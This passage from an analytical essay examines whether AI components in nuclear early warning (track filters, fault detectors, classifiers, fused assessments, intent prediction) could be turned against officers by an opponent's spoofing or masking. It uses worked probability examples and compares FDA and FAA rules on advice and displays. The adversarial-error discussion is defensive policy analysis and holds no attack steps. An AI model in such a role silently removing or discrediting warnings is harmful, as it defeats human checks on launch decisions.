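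Training is also far from any live decision, but a corrupted simulator could teach crews to expect a sign of attack that real attacks do not produce. Instructors have weeks to compare its missile tracks with recordings of real launches. They have no recording of a nuclear attack, so they would need to be more careful with scenarios of a whole war. The simulator also has to be physically separate from the live displays, as the accident of November 1979 showed. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop thought that training and wargaming might suit language models, but added that nobody has explored the risks well.

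After-the-fact analysis means examining logs to find out, for example, why a false alarm happened. It can affect a later alert if engineers use the results to retrain a filter or adjust a threshold. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller 2021), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, warns that corrupted training data are often difficult to detect until the software makes a mistake. The analysis is therefore harmless only if people review every resulting change to the live system. They can take weeks to do so, far longer than they would have during an alert.

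### Systems that can only add alerts

Some designs limit the direction in which software can err. In one, officers watch the sensor data exactly as before, and a learned component can flag something for them but can't remove or downgrade anything. Masking is then harmless, as the earlier calculation showed, if officers search just as carefully when the component flags nothing.

That condition rules out using the software to cut staff, which is a common reason for buying such a system. A command that adds the software and then halves the number of officers on watch is no longer running the system it tested. Even with full staffing, officers may come to rely on the alerts, as the mammogram readers seem to have done. Only training and supervision can keep them checking the screen themselves, even if the designer guarantees that the software removes nothing from it.

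Spoofing is harder to contain with this design, because it allows false alerts. If the unaided crew would have believed 2% of an opponent's attempts, the aided crew has to reject at least 98% of spoofed alerts to do as well. The West Point cadets rejected about 92% of wrong advice in a much easier task. Officers might do better, since an error that exists only in the software leaves no plume in the satellite data, but they would have to look at those data before an alert could start a conference or send bomber crews to their aircraft.

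Many false alerts could also weaken the human watch that protects against masking. If each alert takes two minutes to dismiss, fifteen in half an hour would occupy one operator completely. The officers would then watch less carefully, although nobody had changed their instructions. The command could limit this by assigning one operator to the alerts and another to watch the unfiltered data.

Hruby and Miller describe a similar division between machine and operator in Russia's warning system. When the system registers a launch, it automatically warns the leadership. A duty officer reports through a separate channel and can argue that the warning is probably an error and should go no further. A doubtful officer therefore cannot silently discard a true warning, but a false one could reach leaders before the officer's objection does. This means the arrangement protects better against human omissions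 than against spoofing.

### Systems that can only raise doubts

The opposite design can cast doubt on an alert but never produce one. The main example is sensor fault detection, in which a learned component looks for unusual patterns in a sensor's readings and notifies officers when the sensor may be broken. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), a November article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, argues that this could help operators recognise when a faulty sensor has caused a warning. Technical failures caused several past false alarms, so the benefit could be large.

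People often regard this function as safe because a wrong report of a fault can't put a missile on the screen. It can, however, persuade officers that a real missile on the screen isn't there. Suppose that in a crisis a satellite alert has brought the chance of attack to 50%. In ordinary use the fault detector flags 80% of false alerts and 1% of true ones. If it flags this alert, the odds fall by a factor of

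0.01/0.8 = 0.0125,

and an officer who trusts the detector puts the chance of attack at about 1%.

Suppose that an attacking opponent can also trigger a false fault report half the time. The detector would then flag about 50% of true alerts, and the factor would be 0.505/0.8, or 0.63. The warning would have a 39% chance of being true, but an officer who went by the peacetime record would dismiss it. The opponent would gain most of the benefit of masking without hiding anything from the satellite.

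Fault detection can also assist spoofing when it reports no fault. With the same peacetime figures, an alert is about five times (0.99/0.2) as likely to come without a fault report if there is an attack as if there is not, so the officer's estimate of an attack rises from 50% to 83%. But an opponent can deceive a sensor that is working perfectly, which leaves the detector no fault to find. If all the false alerts in this crisis were of that kind, the lack of a fault report would be almost no evidence of an attack, and the estimate should have stayed near 50%. The officer might believe that the alert had passed a check, although the detector had only found that the equipment was working.

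So restricting a system to one kind of output still leaves two ways for it to mislead officers:

| Design | If the output is false | If the silence is false |
|---|---|---|
| Only adds alerts | Officers may believe in an attack that is not happening | Officers who relax may miss a real attack |
| Only raises doubts | Officers may dismiss a true warning | Officers may think a false alert has passed a check |

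A cybersecurity monitor has the same weakness when it reports that someone has tampered with a warning feed. Hruby and Miller put reliable communication, which includes cybersecurity, among the most beneficial and least risky uses of AI in nuclear command. That seems right for software that repairs a connection or reroutes a message, but too favourable for software that advises officers during an alert not to believe their data.

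Both kinds of doubt would be much safer if a report of a fault or an intrusion could only start a test. The alert would stay on the screen at its original confidence while engineers checked the sensor against a known signal or officers looked at another sensor. The software could not disconnect the suspect sensor or remove its data from a combined assessment. This works reasonably well for an ICBM, but in the earlier timeline for a submarine missile, the president had three minutes left after a radar comparison. A further two-minute test would leave only one.

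An even safer use is to run fault detection only when there is no alert. Technicians could then investigate each report over hours, and officers would enter a crisis with recently tested equipment. The command would give up some help during an alert, when a fault is most confusing, but it would not give an opponent a way to discredit a warning at that moment.

### Filters and classifiers

A track filter can remove reports but not create them, so it resembles a system that can only flag reports as doubtful, except that officers may never learn which reports it removed. It does little harm under spoofing, because if it fails to remove a false track, officers see a track they would have seen without the filter.

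The surviving track may look more credible, however, because it has passed the filter. A filter that removes 80% of false tracks and keeps every real one multiplies the odds that a surviving track is real by five. The Space Force's figures give one real event for every 1,200 false alarms, which the filter would change to one for every 240. An opponent's false track gains this credibility too if it is sure to pass. The effect is small in quiet times, and training could reduce it by teaching officers that passing the filter is weak evidence that a track is real when an opponent may be trying to deceive the filter.

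In a masking attack, a filter that hides the track fails on all three questions, and having people review every rejected track as it arrives would defeat much of the filter's purpose. Pressure for speed makes such a review less likely. Hruby and Miller report that General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress in February 2020 that people should supervise missile detection instead of approving each result. A person in that supervisory role would not see individual rejections.

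Ranking all the tracks without removing any would keep some of the benefit, provided that somebody read to the end of the list.

An adversarial attack can make a classifier label debris as a missile (spoofing) or a missile as debris (masking). Officers who see launches every day can often check a label against the infrared data, but they have more reason to do so when the label is alarming, so a false "debris" label is more likely to go unchecked. Showing the data beside every label and requiring an officer to confirm the reassuring ones too would reduce this difference.

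Some labels cannot be checked in time. Hruby and Miller suggest that AI with advanced sensors may contribute most to stability by distinguishing a nuclear attack from a conventional one. But a second sensor that confirmed the missile's path would not show whether its warhead was nuclear. An officer would have little besides the software's judgement until the missile landed, and an error in either direction could be disastrous. This function therefore fails the test, even though ordinary missile classification can pass it.

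### Fused assessments, intent and recommendations

An adversarial error in a fused attack assessment is contained only if officers can compare the separate sensor feeds, because otherwise they have no independent check on it. Sensor fusion is closer to use than some of the other advisory functions. Hruby and Miller cite a report that NORAD was already working with the Defense Innovation Unit on Pathfinder, a system that would combine military, commercial and government sensor data to help with early warning.

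Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have taken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, but that depends on where the AI got its data. An AI fed by the corrupted NORAD computer would have received data showing a complete and consistent attack. One fed directly by the satellites and radars would have had no missiles to report, just as the officers who checked those sensors found none. The example strongly supports requiring fused assessments to show which feeds they used, but it doesn't show that every fused assessment would have failed.

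Software that predicts an opponent's intent seems less urgent, because it can run days before any alert. It still affects the decision window by changing what officers expect. In the earlier example, based on a peacetime record, an alert multiplied the odds of attack by 990. The table shows how the officer's estimate after the same alert varies when only the prior expectation changes.

| What the intent software has led the officer to believe | Odds of attack before the alert | Estimate after the alert |
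|---|---|---|
| The opponent is calmer than it seems | 1 to 10,000 | 9% |
| No change | 1 to 1,000 | 50% |
| The opponent is preparing to strike | 1 to 100 | 91% |

An opponent who corrupted the intent software could therefore make an ordinary false alarm convincing without touching the warning system. A reassuring prediction could also make officers dismiss a true alert. Analysts have more time to check such a prediction than a missile alert, but they may have nothing conclusive to check it against, because intentions are partly private and can change. The workshop participants counted predicting an adversary's behaviour among the riskier uses, and the test supports that judgement.

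Recommended responses are even harder to check during an alert. An officer can compare a reported missile with radar data, but no sensor shows whether a president should strike back. A recommendation to launch also implies that the attack is real, so it may strengthen belief in a spoofed attack even if it is based only on another program's report. The false advice in the simulated Korean crises included such a recommendation.

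When an adversary masks an attack that is under way, the equivalent error is advice to wait. That advice is harmless only to a government that can still retaliate afterwards.

Timing makes a large difference, and Lin distinguishes preplanned from real-time target selection. Planners can spend months reviewing options that software helped prepare in peacetime. Hruby and Miller propose that decision-support software always include non-nuclear options. This would prevent the software from presenting a nuclear strike as the only choice, but it would not help a president judge whether a reported attack was real.

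### Where published rankings differ

Published rankings agree with most of this section's judgements about the safest functions. Lin, the workshop participants and the retired general Shanahan all rate some weapons maintenance or design work as low-risk. A policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists gives the same rating to modelling how warheads age. It adds that an insecure model could leak technical data about the weapons, which is a real danger but a different one from misleading officers.

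The largest disagreement is over decision support. In their paper's summary, Hruby and Miller call AI for decision support "relatively low risk" and probably stabilising. They count both situational awareness, which involves fusing data, and developing response options as decision support. They argue mainly that leaders with more complete information could be less tempted to use nuclear weapons, for instance if software established that social media had spread panic about an attack that wasn't happening.

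A system that can reassure leaders could also discredit a true warning. Hruby and Miller recognise part of the problem, warning that a wrong analysis could move from conventional systems into nuclear command. They also write that people may struggle to notice an error in early-warning software, or to reach an independent result in time. This concern applies equally to a combined picture of a conflict, so by this test, decision support during an alert is much riskier than their summary rates it. The two ratings are closer if the support consists of plans that people have reviewed in advance.

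The 2025 workshop summary classes some early-warning uses of AI as "low-stakes". These uses involve classic AI, meaning rule-based software that merges several streams of data and is easier to inspect than a learned component. But an officer who sees only the merged result cannot compare its sources, whether or not the software learned from data. Errors can also arise without machine learning, as when a faulty chip caused false warnings in June 1980.

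The participants were less concerned about outputs that people can validate without time pressure. That view fits the test better, because early warning rarely allows time for validation. The federation's later memo accordingly assigns "significantly higher stakes" to AI in early warning and decision support than to AI that models ageing warheads. The low-stakes label should probably apply only to merging data in ways that keep the original feeds visible.

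Lin's criteria come closest to the test. A use is less risky if:

- mistakes have minor consequences
- commercial firms are pursuing something similar
- people have time to review the output
- they can compare it with a clear truth
- the rest of the system works without it
- a separate mechanism can limit the worst results of a failure.

Lin considers a use more advisable the more of these conditions it meets. A track filter would meet a fair number of them. Firms build comparable software for detecting anomalies, engineers can test the filter against recorded launches, and the existing processing could continue if the filter failed. But the filter could hide a missile that an unaided crew would have noticed.

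The difference arises because Lin's list covers the risks of AI in general, including accidents and poor design, while containment concerns only what an opponent could do through it. Lin also gives each use a single verdict, which would hide the fact that a filter is mostly harmless under spoofing but dangerous under masking. A government deciding whether to buy the software at all would need both approaches.

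*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), from the US defence research organisation CNA, groups the ways AI could reduce nuclear risk under four purposes: making weapons safer and more secure, making forces better able to survive an attack, giving leaders more time to decide, and de-escalating crises. An adversarial error in work on the weapons themselves would mostly be harmless. Decision time is harder to assess, because a filter, a fused assessment and a faster radar could all provide more of it, but the consequences of an opponent's interference would be very different for each. CNA also lists the compression of decision time as a risk, so it doesn't assume that faster software always gives leaders longer to think.

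Agahi's article presents track filtering and fault detection as ways to rule out false alarms. Agahi is right that they could do so in ordinary use, and also warns against relying too much on automated assessments. But both functions do poorly on the test under masking, because the same output that makes them useful is what an opponent launching a real attack would want from the software.

Judging functions separately could also make international promises easier to specify. The summary of the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. States could promise, for example, to keep unfiltered sensor data available to warning crews. Lin doubts that states could verify limits on military AI, because inspectors would have to know what code a computer was running. A government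 could still keep the data available for its own protection.

### How medicine and aviation treat advice

American regulators already distinguish between kinds of medical advice, although a clinician makes the final decision in every case. Under a 2016 law, some clinical decision support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published revised guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but it explains how the agency reads the law's four conditions:

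- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic devices and sensors.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a professional's judgement with recommendations and does not replace or direct that judgement.
- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

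The software has to meet all four conditions. A comparable rule for missile warning would exempt very little. A learned filter would fail the first condition because it works on sensor signals, no matter how many officers reviewed its output before a launch.

The last condition is close to the requirement for a timely check. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation for the FDA, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that the agency considers both how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. They warn of errors of commission and omission, and say that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users have too little time to consider other information. Software that alerts a professional to a possible stroke or sepsis therefore remains a regulated device. Such an alarm only adds information, as the extra alerts in a warning centre do, but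 the FDA still doesn't treat it as harmless.

Pairs of examples in the guidance show how much the time available matters. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event, but it still oversees the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA makes a similar distinction between advice on chronic back pain and on acute back pain after an injury. In each pair, the software does much the same job and a professional still decides, but the professional has less opportunity to disagree in the urgent case.

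Earlier policy favoured a list of options, but under the FDA's 2026 revision, software that gives a single recommendation can also escape enforcement if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. The FDA also moved urgency from the third condition to the fourth, so it is now part of judging whether a professional can review the advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds little change in how the agency treats urgent advice in practice and notes that "time critical" is still undefined.

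Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from another law firm, describes the concern about automation bias as controversial and criticises the evidence the FDA cites for it. The experiments on wrong medical advice support the concern better than that criticism suggests, though they also show that the size of the bias varies a good deal with expertise and the task. Under the FDA's rules, a sepsis alarm can still go on sale if it meets the requirements for a device, so the medical approach would lead to closer testing of urgent warning software, not necessarily to a ban.

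Aviation regulators apply a stricter principle to instruments. A pilot can disregard a display, just as an officer can disregard an alert, but the US Federal Aviation Administration still rates a display's failures by what they could do to the aircraft. Under its 2014 guidance on electronic flight displays for large aircraft, misleading information about attitude (whether the aircraft is climbing, descending or banking) on both pilots' main displays has to be "extremely improbable". In practice, that means about one chance in a billion per flight hour. The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe of this kind.

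If only one pilot's display is misleading, the guidance accepts a chance of about one in ten million per flight hour, and the crew can discover the error from the other pilot's correct display. The agency also treats the loss of both main displays less severely than false information on both, provided that a standby instrument still works. Pilots who see a blank screen know to look elsewhere, but they may follow a believable false horizon into the ground. The regulators are thus more lenient when pilots have independent evidence and can notice an error, but they do not excuse a dangerous display just because the pilot has authority over the controls.

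The numerical limits wouldn't transfer to missile warning, because they describe chance failures rather than errors timed by an opponent. The ban on catastrophic single failures would transfer more easily. A warning centre that followed it could not let one learned component supply every display that officers use to judge whether an attack is real.
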